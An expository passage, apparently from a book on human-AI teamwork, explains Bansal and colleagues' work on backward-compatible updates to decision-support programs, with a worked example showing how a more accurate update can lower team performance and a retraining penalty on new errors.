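A partner can also become less predictable when its designers improve it. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied programs that advise people on decisions. Users learn when to trust such a program and when to overrule it. In a shorter paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, they explain that an update can make the program more accurate but lower the team's performance if the program no longer behaves as its users have learned to expect.

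Suppose a program is right in 80 of every 100 cases, and its 20 errors are all on one recognizable kind of case. Users learn to decide those cases themselves and get 18 of them right, so the team gets 98 right. An update then raises the program's accuracy to 90 by fixing all 20 old errors but adding ten new ones among the other 80 cases. Users who still decide the 20 themselves and accept the program's advice on the other 80 get 18 and 70 right. The team's total falls from 98 to 88, even though the program is more accurate.

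Here, unlike in most of the coordination games, the partner changed after its users had learned to work with it.

Bansal and colleagues examined three high-stakes classification tasks and found that standard training methods did not produce updates compatible with users' experience. They proposed penalizing new errors during retraining. In simplified form, the program minimizes

error on all cases + λ × error on cases the old version got right.

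A larger λ preserves more of what users have learned but may lower overall accuracy. Bansal and colleagues varied λ and produced updates that were more compatible but still accurate. The penalty is similar to the one that keeps a game-playing agent close to human play, but it preserves what users have learned about one particular program.

Whether an incompatible update is worthwhile depends partly on how long people will use it. If the ten new errors in the example also follow a recognizable pattern, users can eventually learn to decide those cases themselves. If they get nine of the ten right, the team's total rises to 99, one more than before the update. But if learning the pattern takes 100 cases, the team makes ten fewer correct decisions during that time and needs another 1,000 cases to make up the difference. If the new errors follow no pattern, users can do no better than accept all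 the advice and get 90 right. The older, less accurate program would then remain the better partner because its users knew when not to trust it.
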